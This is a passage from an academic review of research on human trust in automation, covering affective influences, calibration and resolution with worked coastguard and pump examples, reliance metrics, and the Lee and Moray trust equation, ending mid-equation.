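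In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured both knowledge and skin conductance. Thirty-two people, mostly postgraduates, each drew 100 cards and answered questions after the first 20 cards and then after every 10. Half answered the open questions and half the detailed ones. Most knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and until then their skin responses before a draw did not differ between good and bad decks. In this early period, responses after a loss were larger for the bad decks, but only among players who showed knowledge of the decks. Reactions to losses may therefore help people to learn, even if no bodily warning comes first. With only 32 players, the experiment could have missed a small warning signal. But the original evidence for such a signal was also weak. Fernie and Tunney point out that the difference in 1997 was never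 statistically significant.

The evidence from patients is also disputed. Stocco and Fum (2007) note that Fellows and Farah questioned the exact nature of the patients' impairment. If the patients choose badly for some reason other than a lack of emotion, their choices are weak evidence of how emotion contributes to trust.

### Mood and liking

In 2011, Merritt directly tested how feelings affect the use of automation. Participants watched video clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then looked for threats in X-ray images with advice from a fictitious automated system. At five points, she measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought it was and they were themselves. Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout. Early in the task, only liking predicted reliance, and later trust did. Participants' beliefs about the system's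 accuracy and their own had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

These results fit Lee and See's view that beliefs affect reliance indirectly, through an attitude. But the mood came from a video unrelated to the system's performance. Lee and See's affective route concerns feelings that arise when the automation itself meets or breaks expectations. Those feelings can carry useful information, such as the alarm our screener feels when the software misses a knife, which is a reason to trust it less. A good mood from breakfast gives her no reason to trust it more. Merritt's experiment is therefore better evidence that irrelevant feelings can distort trust than that the affective route works as Lee and See describe.

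The effect may also be hard to reproduce. In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Merritt, Shirase (2026) tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear before a similar X-ray task. Some of the emotions were successfully induced, but they had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Participants' general propensity to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid, as Lee and See would expect. The null result for emotion makes a large, dependable effect of mood less likely, though it does not rule out a small one.

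*Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* did find that happiness and high reliability both increased affective trust, the part of trust that consists of feeling. In this driving-simulator experiment, 48 students spent 12 minutes on a writing task meant to make them happy, angry or neutral, then drove with humanoid robots as guides. A humanoid robot that talks to the driver may evoke more feeling than an X-ray aid, and a measure of affective trust may detect that feeling more easily than a measure of general trust.

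### Attitudes that people cannot report

Participants can report only the feelings they are aware of. In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied implicit attitudes to automation, which are evaluations that people may hold without noticing them. They concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, and that researchers may need to measure both implicit and explicit influences on trust. They also suggested that changing implicit attitudes might help to calibrate trust.

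Researchers usually measure implicit attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words or pictures into paired categories. If someone sorts faster when robots share a response key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers infer a negative association. In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, the test indicated reservations about trusting a robot over a human, while answers to two trust questionnaires varied with how reliably the robot behaved. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relationship between implicit and explicit attitudes among 53 people.

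Low agreement between implicit and stated attitudes could mean that people have feelings they cannot report, or that the implicit test measures something else. Karpinski and Hilton (2001), in *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, found no correlation between the test and people's stated attitudes, and in one of their studies the stated attitudes predicted behaviour while the test did not. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* takes the view that implicit measures predict behaviour better, but acknowledges that the field has no recognised implicit measure for artificial agents. An implicit score is convincing evidence of a hidden influence on trust only if it still predicts reliance when researchers control for stated trust.

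### Polite and rude automation

Miller suggested in 2002 that people apply rules of etiquette to computers. According to Lee and See, this could affect trust in two ways. If a machine has the manners of a good colleague, people may class it as one and expect it to perform like one. A breach of manners may also cause bad feeling.

In 2004, Parasuraman and Miller tested the idea on 16 people, some of them pilots, in a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated aid advised them on engine faults. The polite version of the aid gave five seconds' warning before its advice, gave no advice if the participant was already taking the right step by its reckoning, and waited for one check to end before urging the next. The rude version did none of this. The advice was correct for either six or eight of every ten faults.

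Participants diagnosed more faults correctly when the aid was more reliable and when it was polite. They made almost as many correct diagnoses with the polite aid at 60 per cent reliability as with the rude aid at 80 per cent. Trust ratings followed the same pattern. Some of the extra trust in the polite aid was deserved, because people performed better with it even though its advice was no more accurate.

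The rude aid's effects may have come from its interruptions. To check this, Parasuraman and Miller interrupted four more people with only general reminders, and found that intrusiveness had no significant effect on diagnosis or trust. They took this as evidence that the rudeness mattered rather than the interruptions, but four people are far too few to establish that.

*The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) presents a larger puzzle. It also used aids that were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time, but bad etiquette increased both reliance and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically. Because of this, participants did better with the most capable aid, but they reported a heavier workload and less confidence in themselves.

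The loss of self-confidence may explain the result. Under Gao and Lee's formula, a user who loses self-confidence will rely more on the machine even if she trusts it no more than before. A designer who saw only the rise in reliance might think that rudeness had increased users' trust.

### Telling the routes apart

Neither etiquette experiment can establish which route produced the effect, because Lee and See link manners to both the analogical and affective routes. Research on trust in websites has a similar problem. In focus groups with 109 people, Metzger and colleagues found that users judge websites by rules of thumb, such as whether they recognise the site's name, whether others recommend it and whether it violates their expectations. Lee and See would assign reputation to the analogical route and broken expectations to the affective one, but Metzger and colleagues treat both as rules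 of thumb.

Liao and Sundar compare the three routes with theories that have only two processes: systematic processing, in which people evaluate content carefully, and heuristic processing, in which they respond to cues. These theories predict more clearly when people will switch between processes. Users who lack the motivation or ability to examine the content should rely more on cues. Lee and See say that the balance between their routes depends on the relationship, the available information and how it is displayed, but they don't specify which route will prevail in a given case.

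Changes in trust from one moment to the next also do not show whether people are reasoning or reacting emotionally. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Emotion could explain this, but so could keeping count of the aid's successes and failures. If an aid has been right in 9 of 10 trials, one more success raises its success rate from 90 to 90.9 per cent, while one failure lowers it to 81.8, a change nine times as large. Participants also showed outcome bias, judging a decision by how it happened to turn out, and a contrast effect, in which one result changes how people react to the next. These findings are harder to explain by counting, but even they could be errors of reasoning that involve no emotion.

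### Belief questions about an affective attitude

Lee and See write that "ultimately trust is an affective response", but many trust questionnaires mainly measure beliefs. One item in *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of pointing cues, is "I can rely on this automated system to act consistently", which a person could agree with while feeling nothing. The scale in *Motivation to interaction media*, a study of autonomous vehicles, includes both a belief, that a display is deceptive, and something closer to a feeling, being wary of it.

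Merritt measured trust and liking on separate scales, which affects how to read her 2011 results. Her trust items cover general trust, ability and benevolence, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such scales. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes her liking scale as measuring feelings towards the automation, such as wishing it were not around. Only liking predicted reliance early in her experiment. If trust is ultimately a feeling, some of what she called liking may be trust in Lee and See's sense. But trust involves more than liking, because a person can be fond of a machine and still not expect it to help her reach her goals.

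Lee and See could reply that feelings influence the answers even when the questions are about beliefs, and Merritt's finding that happiness raised trust ratings supports this. But the reply makes their claim hard to refute with a questionnaire, since feelings might have influenced any answer about a belief.

Patients with prefrontal damage could provide a better test, if their problem really is a lack of emotion. If feeling matters as much as Lee and See believe, such a patient should be able to report that an X-ray aid has begun to miss knives, yet keep accepting its advice. If patients instead reduced their reliance as readily as healthy users did, analysis and analogy would be enough to guide reliance.

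## Calibration, resolution and specificity as measures of appropriate trust

A user's trust in automation helps her only if it matches what the automation can do, whether that trust comes from analysis, analogy or feeling. Lee and See call trust that matches "appropriate", and they describe the match by its calibration, resolution and specificity. A user's trust can be good on one of these measures and poor on another.

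### The definitions and the diagram

Calibration is the correspondence between trust and the automation's capabilities. It is poor when trust exceeds those capabilities (overtrust) or falls short of them (undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust"). Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Specificity can be functional or temporal. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of particular functions and modes rather than the capability of the whole system. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability rather than only long-term ones. Lee and See count changes of situation under temporal specificity, as when a driver trusts her cruise control less because it has started to snow.

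A diagram in the 2004 review plots a person's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal line, trust matches capability and leads to appropriate use. The area above the line is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and the area below it is undertrust, which leads to disuse. The diagram also shows resolution, though not specificity. Poor resolution maps a wide range of capability onto a narrow range of trust, while good resolution maps a range of capability onto the same range of trust.

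Lee and See credit the idea of calibration to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994), and the idea of resolution to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes Lee and See's account as the first conceptual model to relate calibration, resolution and capability.

Trust can also match capability by luck. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, report that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which is at the right level, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who guesses a system's quality correctly has well-grounded trust without justification, while someone who reads convincing but forged test reports has justified trust that is far too high. Lee and See's calibration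 concerns only the level of trust, so the guesser's trust counts as better calibrated than the reader's.

### Two officers in fog

Suppose a coastguard station uses software to identify approaching ships. The software correctly identifies 95 per cent of ships in clear weather and 55 per cent in fog, and the two conditions are equally common. An officer working by hand correctly identifies 70 per cent in any weather. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Lee and See. In this example, trust means the officer's estimate of the chance that the software will identify a ship correctly.

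| | Clear weather | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's success rate | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Ann's trust | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ben's trust | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Ann's trust is right on average but has no resolution. Ben's trust is always 0.10 too low but has full resolution, because it falls by 0.40 when the software's success rate falls by the same amount. Suppose each officer uses the software when trust exceeds 0.70. Ann always uses it and succeeds in 75 per cent of cases. Ben uses it in clear weather and works by hand in fog, so his success rate is the average of 95 and 70 per cent, or 82.5 per cent, which is the highest possible for someone who knows only the weather.

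Ann's average hides two errors. On Lee and See's diagram, she is 0.20 below the diagonal in clear weather and 0.20 above it in fog. If calibration means a match at every level of capability, she is badly calibrated, and perfect calibration would already include full resolution. The two ideas are fully separate only if calibration refers to the average level of trust. Writing trust (T) as a straight-line function of capability (C) makes the separation easier to see:

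T = a + bC.

Here b is the resolution, and trust matches capability everywhere only if a is 0 and b is 1. Ann has a = 0.75 and b = 0, while Ben has a = −0.10 and b = 1. The average squared gap between trust and capability is then

(average gap)² + (1 − b)² × (variance of C).

The variance of C is 0.04 in this example, so Ann's squared gap is 0.04, all from poor resolution. Ben's is 0.01, all from the average level.

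Ben's advantage depends on how well the officers perform by hand. If they succeeded in only 50 per cent of cases, and used the software whenever their trust exceeded 0.50, the software would be the better choice in all weather. Ann would still succeed in 75 per cent of cases, but Ben would stop using the software in fog and succeed in 72.5 per cent. If manual success were 70 per cent again but Ben's trust were too low by 0.30, a larger error than before, he would never use the software and would do worse than Ann. Resolution helps when the software performs better than the officer in some conditions and worse in others, provided that the officer's trust also rises above and falls below the level of manual performance.

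The same numbers also illustrate functional specificity. Suppose the weather is always clear, and the software identifies a ship's type correctly 95 per cent of the time but its speed only 55 per cent. An officer who forms a single opinion of the software, at 0.75, uses it for both jobs and gets 75 per cent of them right. An officer who judges the functions separately gets 82.5 per cent right. To judge them separately, the first officer needs results broken down by function, and a better overall average would not help him.

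To illustrate temporal specificity, suppose fog arrives halfway through a four-hour watch. An officer whose trust falls at once gets 82.5 per cent of ships right. Trust often lags behind capability, however, and if his takes an hour to fall below 0.70, he relies on the software for an hour of fog and gets 78.75 per cent right. The problem was more serious on the Royal Majesty, where the officers' trust apparently did not change when the GPS receiver lost its satellite signal.

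Specificity does not guarantee resolution. If an officer's trust drops from 0.76 to 0.74 as soon as fog appears, she is responding to the right condition at the right time, but the drop is too small to change what she does.

### Trust that spreads from one aid to another

Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two ways a driver might react when her adaptive cruise control fails, which differ in functional specificity. If her trust is component-specific, she loses trust only in the cruise control. If it is system-wide, she also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

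Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009) compared the two accounts in a simulated drone flight. Participants checked two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid, and could accept or ignore the aid's advice. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, and that an unreliable aid reduced trust in a reliable one. Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* describes a similar test with 36 people, who also did a tracking task while they watched the gauges. With this extra work, an operator may find it easier to keep one opinion of the whole panel than a separate one of each aid.

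The sample was small and came from one university, and there were only two gauges, so the unreliable aid made up half the system. Rice and Geels addressed the second problem in 2010 by using four gauges, three with perfect aids and one with an imperfect aid. They also dropped the competing task. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges in 2013, one of which had an aid that was either perfect or 70 per cent reliable. The loss of trust spread in both studies, and in the eight-gauge study, false alarms caused more of it than missed faults did.

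Rice and colleagues then looked for the same effect in imagined situations. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, and told some of them that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. Those people trusted the masks less, and they also had less trust in other equipment, including the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. In a second study with 120 people, a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car reduced trust in equipment such as the antilock brakes. But in both studies the size of the drop varied from device to device, so people were not treating the aircraft or the car as a single unit. Their trust had some functional specificity, though less than the component-specific account requires.

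Only one personal characteristic in these surveys predicted who would lose trust in the equipment that had not failed. People who said they felt negative when automated devices fail lost more trust, and this accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in the flight study and 18 per cent in the car study. Lee and See would expect feelings to have this effect. However, saying that failures make you feel negative about automation is nearly the same as saying that they reduce your trust in it.

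Losing trust in one component because another failed is a mistake only if the components are independent. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks drop for no reason might sensibly wonder how well the airline maintains the rest of the aircraft. In the gauge experiments, the researchers set the reliability of each aid separately, so one aid's errors were no evidence about another's. This makes the experiments better evidence of poor functional specificity than the surveys, even though the surveys involved more familiar machines.

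General-purpose language models may make functional specificity harder to achieve. Users get translations, arithmetic and legal citations through the same chat window, with no separate indicators to compare, so they must work out where one function ends and another begins.

### Whether well-calibrated users do better

If appropriate trust prevents misuse and disuse, people whose trust is better calibrated should get better results. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, using an automated aid for screening baggage. The aid's reliability rose or fell through 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent over successive blocks of the task. One of their measures was "trust sensitivity", how far a user's trust changes when the aid's reliability changes, which is close to Lee and See's resolution. Calibration had very little association with how well people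 performed or how often they noticed the aid's failures.

The range of reliabilities may partly explain the result. The aid was never less than 80 per cent reliable, so a participant who could do no better than that by eye had good reason to follow it throughout, even if her trust tracked every change in its reliability. Ben benefits from his resolution only because fog makes the software worse than he is. Also, a screener who knows that an aid is right 85 per cent of the time still does not know which bags it has got wrong. A harder test of Lee and See's claim would let the aid become clearly worse than people working alone.

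People also seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See report that some people's trust changes substantially with the automation's capability while others' changes little, and they suggest that trusting people may adjust better. Pop and colleagues (2015) found some support for this in a baggage-screening experiment with 225 people. According to *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), the aid's reliability rose from 60 to 80 per cent for one group, fell from 100 to 80 for another and stayed at 80 for the rest. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to the changes.

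### The lack of a common scale

Ann's and Ben's trust was expressed as a probability, so it made sense to subtract it from the software's success rate. In most studies, trust is a score on a questionnaire. Suppose a user rates her trust at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the system succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who sets 1 equal to zero and 7 equal to one will convert her rating to 0.67 and conclude that she undertrusts the system. A researcher who divides by 7 will get 0.71 and conclude that she overtrusts it. Nothing about the user or the system determines which conversion is right, so researchers can't say whether her trust matches the system's capability until they adopt a convention.

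Asking a user to estimate how often a system succeeds would measure a belief, whereas Lee and See define trust as an attitude that rests on such beliefs. Someone may know that a system is 95 per cent reliable and still feel uneasy about it. Their belief is accurate if it matches the system's actual reliability, but it is much less clear what level of unease would be accurate.

Capability is also hard to reduce to one number. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, lists five properties of automation that researchers could in principle measure: its statistical reliability, its usefulness, its robustness when the task varies, how understandable it is, and whether it indicates to the user what it will do next. He argues that their importance depends entirely on context. For the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, reliability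 is critical and almost nothing else matters. A coffee maker that works well may still be returned because of its colour. Someone must therefore decide how much each property counts before placing a system on Lee and See's single axis for capability.

Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016), in *How users adjust trust in automation*, found that changes in trust depended partly on the quality of a decision aid's recommendations and partly on users' ability to do the task themselves. Two people with equally accurate views of an aid could therefore give it different trust ratings.

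One way to avoid needing a common scale for trust and reliability is to compare changes in trust instead of levels. Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 studies that tried to calibrate trust and found that the most common method was to check whether people gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable system than to a less reliable one. But they point out that people may rank two systems correctly and still overtrust both.

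Other studies calculate the correlation between trust and capability, which also works with any pair of scales but ignores the size of the changes. The officer whose trust moves between 0.76 and 0.74 with the weather has a perfect correlation, and so does Ben. Merritt's trust sensitivity accounts for size, but Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that a highly sensitive user may be overreacting. Identifying an overreaction again requires a common scale, as does Lee and See's description of good resolution, in which capability maps onto "the same range" of trust. Comparing changes can show that one group of users has more resolution than another on the same questionnaire, but not that either group has enough.

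Another approach is to measure behavior, because the task can then supply the scale. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles. They could check each image themselves or delegate it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could therefore calculate the ideal amount of delegation for an aid of a given reliability. A participant who delegated 18 images might count as overtrusting the aid, and one who delegated only 10 as undertrusting it. Eighteen of the 96 studies used a measure of this kind. It avoids the problem of units, but delegation alone doesn't establish overtrust, since someone who delegates 18 images may simply want less work.

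### Scoring reliance case by case

Much research on AI advice scores each decision without reference to trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) quote Schemmer and colleagues' 2023 definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

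The simplest score is the percentage of cases in which a person accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. Coastguard officers Ann and Ben each receive the software's answers for 100 ships in clear weather and 100 in fog. Ann accepts all the answers, and 150 of them are right, so she scores 75 per cent. Ben accepts 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones in clear weather, then rejects 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones in fog. He acts appropriately in 140 of the 200 cases and scores 70 per cent. Ben scores lower than Ann, although he identifies more ships, because rejecting a right answer in fog counts against him even when he reaches the same answer by hand.

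Two stricter measures count only the cases in which the advice could make a difference. Each person must answer before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage of right first answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong. If the officers' errors are independent of the software's, Ann scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while Ben scores 63 and 90. The two scores together show that Ann never corrects the software, which a single score would not show.

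Studies of explanations show why researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, ranging from 0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the gain and from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the loss, but they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI system whether or not it was right.

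*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a single score. Adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system combined its advice from different types of data, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If advice is right more often than wrong, people can raise their score by following it more. Separate advice measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice, so breaking information down by component will not necessarily make users more discriminating.

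Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Seven reported that an intervention improved it, five reported that an intervention made it worse, and six found no explicit effect. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may have had little knowledge to help them recognise a wrong answer.

Case-by-case scoring also relies on hindsight. Each of the five wrong answers that Ben accepts in clear weather counts as over-reliance, although following software that is right 95 per cent of the time is a sensible policy. To avoid those errors, he would have to check individual ships, which takes time and might introduce errors of his own. People who check more may also trust the system less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI system,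 while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more.

### Appropriate trust without appropriate reliance

Ben shows that a person can rely on automation appropriately when his trust is too low. A person can also rely on it inappropriately when her trust is accurate. Suppose a third officer, Cara, knows that the software succeeds in 95 per cent of cases in clear weather and 55 per cent in fog, so her trust is perfect by every one of Lee and See's measures. But she believes that she would succeed in only 50 per cent of cases by hand, when she would actually succeed in 70. She therefore uses the software in fog and succeeds in 75 per cent of cases overall, no more than Ann does.

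An early experiment showed a similar gap between what people think of a system and what they do with it. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, Bauhs and Cooke reported in 1994 that information about an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Wischnewski and colleagues describe a study in which Khastgir and colleagues told people about the capabilities and limitations of automated vehicles. Trust increased for both a high-capability and a low-capability vehicle, and accidents decreased for the low-capability vehicle. Greater trust in a poor vehicle need not lead to misuse, because a driver who knows when the vehicle will fail can safely use it the rest of the time. A trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

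Records of behaviour can mislead in the same way. Baltes and colleagues criticise research, some of it by employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, that equates trust in a coding assistant with the rate at which developers accept its code. Deadlines can also affect that rate, and even if it measured trust alone, a high rate would be appropriate only if the code was good.

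## How trust and reliance feed back on each other

Lee and See draw their model as a loop because people learn what automation can do mostly by using it, and they tend to use it when they already trust it. Someone who distrusts a system and leaves it switched off learns little about it, so her trust is unlikely to grow even if the system is good.

### Two operators who start almost level

Suppose an automatic pump controller succeeds in 90 per cent of its jobs. Two operators each believe that they would succeed in 70 per cent by hand, and each uses the controller only when their trust in it, expressed as a probability, is above 0.70. Every use closes a fifth of the gap between trust and the controller's true capability:

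new trust = old trust + 0.2 × (0.90 − old trust).

These figures are illustrative. The first operator's trust starts at 0.72, so she uses the controller and her trust rises to 0.756, then to 0.785, and after ten uses to about 0.88. The second operator's trust starts at 0.68, so he never switches the controller on and his trust stays there. If he is right about his own skill, he loses 20 successes in every 100 jobs because of an initial difference of 0.04.

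Lee and See expect this kind of feedback to push people towards fully automatic or fully manual control. They suggest it may also explain why trust varies so much between operators, since a slight difference in predisposition can decide whether someone engages the automation at all.

In this example, the loop corrects overtrust but preserves undertrust. If the controller succeeded in only 60 per cent of jobs and an operator began with trust of 0.95, her trust would fall below 0.70 after six uses and she would stop using it. An operator who trusts the controller too little to use it doesn't get the experience that would correct his undertrust. Lee and See describe one way out, exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse results for a while to learn how a system behaves. A single trial would raise the second operator's trust to 0.724, and he would then keep using the controller.

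Luck matters too, because each job either succeeds or fails. Suppose trust moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after a success and a fifth of the way towards 0 after a failure. The first operator will give up for good if the controller fails in any of her first four uses, and the chance of this is 34 per cent. If the first failure comes on the fifth use, her trust falls only to 0.708 and she keeps using the controller.

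### Watching a system without using it

The second operator cannot learn whether to trust the pump controller, because it does nothing while he works by hand. Lee and See contrast this with an aid that marks possible targets on a display. A user who doesn't rely on the marks still sees them and can compare them with what is there, so her trust can change anyway. In general, automation that people aren't relying on is easier to observe if it gathers information than if it carries out actions.

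Lee and See offer this as one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment after the automation became reliable again. The explanation is plausible, but operators may also have reasoned that a controller that had failed before could fail again.

High trust can also cut off information. Muir and Moray found that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and in the last experiment of Lee's dissertation, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Operators who monitor less can miss occasional faults while their trust continues to grow. Lee and See use this cycle to explain why people with several tasks missed failures in very reliable automation, whereas people who only monitored it detected almost all of them. Misses also occurred among experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent.

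Moray's alternative explanation was that looking only occasionally at something that seldom fails may be the best use of limited attention, even though it means missing some failures. Both explanations predict missed failures, so the misses alone cannot show which is right. In one flight simulation, participants became substantially better at detecting later failures after an automated engine-monitoring task was handed back to them for ten minutes. Temporarily returning a task to people is therefore a practical way to interrupt the cycle under either explanation.

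### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray put numbers on part of the loop. According to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, participants in the 1992 experiment ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings:

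T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1).

T(t) is trust on the current trial and T(t−1) is trust on the previous one. F is the size of a fault, which Lee and Moray coded from 1 to 4. The codes stand for average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35 per cent between the operator's setting and what the plant delivered. P is performance, as a percentage of the best the system could achieve. The full model also has a random term for influences it leaves out.

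The first coefficient measures inertia, since 57 per cent of the previous trial's trust carries over to the next. Lee and Moray found that adding information from even earlier trials did not improve the fit.

If performance stays at 80 and there are no faults (F = 0), trust in the equation settles at 9.1. A single fault of the largest size, with performance unchanged, lowers trust to 6.2 on that trial. It then returns to 8.6 on the next trial and 8.8 on the one after. Lee and See report the same pattern for acute (temporary) faults, where the largest effect comes at once and the rest fades exponentially.

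If the same fault is chronic (permanent), trust in the equation falls to 6.2, 5.6 and 5.4, and eventually to about 5.0. Real operators' trust fell only until they understood the fault and learned to work around it, and then began to recover. The equation has no term for understanding, so it can reproduce this recovery only if the workaround improves performance.

The performance term is also flawed because it measures the operator and the automation together. When an operator skilfully makes up for a bad pump, the equation predicts that she will trust the pump more. The equation also gives a trust of 10.3 out of 10 when performance is 90 and there are no faults, so it is unreliable far outside the conditions of the experiment. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model does not explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these influences.

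The equation describes how events change trust, but it does not include reliance, so it covers only half of the loop. Lee and Moray modelled the other half, how trust affects reliance, in 1994. Lee and See confuse the two models when they credit the equation for trust with explaining 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in reliance. Lee's dissertation attributes that fit to the separate model, which predicted operators' use of three automatic controllers from their trust, self-confidence and individual biases. Another experiment with different faults confirmed that this model described operators' use of automation, and the biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation. Some of the fit may therefore come from each person's settled habits and not from changes in trust.

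### Faults, first impressions and thresholds

A fault damages trust less if people can predict it. Lee and See cite work by Riley showing that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too little can set it higher. Conversely, operators can lose trust in automation that performs well if it does something they did not expect.

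Early failures have lasting effects. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that when automation started out unreliable, trust and reliance remained lower even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. The feedback loop can explain both results, because people who stop using a system early miss its improvement, while people who have seen it work well keep using it when it becomes less reliable. Good early experience therefore seems to protect trust, but high expectations without that experience may endanger it. Lee and See also report that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it once they find that it is not.

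Several researchers have looked for a level of reliability below which trust falls sharply. Lee and See report estimates of 90 per cent from Moray and colleagues, 70 per cent from Kantowitz and colleagues, and 60 per cent from Fox. They conclude that no single level leads to distrust and disuse, because the effect of failures depends on when they happen, what consequences they have and what the operator expected.

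The pump example shows why a single threshold would be surprising. An operator who succeeds in 70 per cent of jobs by hand should give up on a controller that falls below 70 per cent, while a colleague who succeeds in 85 per cent should give up once it falls below 85 per cent. Kantowitz's participants were drivers using a navigation aid, for whom an error might mean a few minutes in traffic, whereas an error in a chemical plant could be far more serious. Even one person may not have a fixed threshold. Lee and See suggest that trust may show hysteresis, a delayed response that depends on the direction of change, so that people trust automation at 70 per cent reliability more when its reliability is falling than when it is rising.

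### Where context enters

In Lee and See's loop, reputation and gossip first affect the beliefs a person forms. Her predisposition to trust, her culture and the structure of her organisation then affect how her trust develops. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence later affect whether she decides to rely on the automation.

Experience should weaken the influence of predisposition, but the loop implies that some people never gain that experience. The second pump operator's initial caution would affect him for as long as he worked by hand. Predisposition should therefore fade mainly where people have to use the automation or can watch it work when they aren't using it.

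The 1993 complacency experiment is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the loop. If trusting people monitor less, high scorers should have missed more failures, but they detected more (53.4 per cent against 18.7). Lee and See suggest that trusting people adjust their trust better, and a 1996 study of trust between people gives this some support. But the automation's reliability was constant in the 1993 comparison, so it doesn't show how well either group would have adjusted their trust if reliability had changed.

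An organisation can supply evidence that a person has not gathered. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a colleague's good report might raise the second pump operator's trust above 0.70 and lead him to start using the controller. A bad report could stop the first operator from ever trying it.

The evidence on culture mostly concerns trust between people. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans trusted people in general more and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese valued relationships based on personal ties more. Lee and See also treat occupations as cultures. They cite a study by Riley in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. Since pilots have used far more automation, this difference may simply reflect the feedback between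 trust and reliance. Lee and See acknowledge that very little research had examined how any of these contexts affects trust in automation.

### Gao and Lee's model of repeated choices

A model of the full loop must include both the effect of trust on a choice and the effect of the choice's result on trust. Gao and Lee (2006) built such a model in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. They started from decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend had developed to describe how a preference forms during a single decision. In that theory, a person's attention shifts between the possible outcomes of each option as she deliberates, and her preference changes with it. Gao and Lee adapted the theory to the many successive decisions of someone supervising a machine.

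In their model, trust at decision n is

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n−1) + s × B(n) + e(n),

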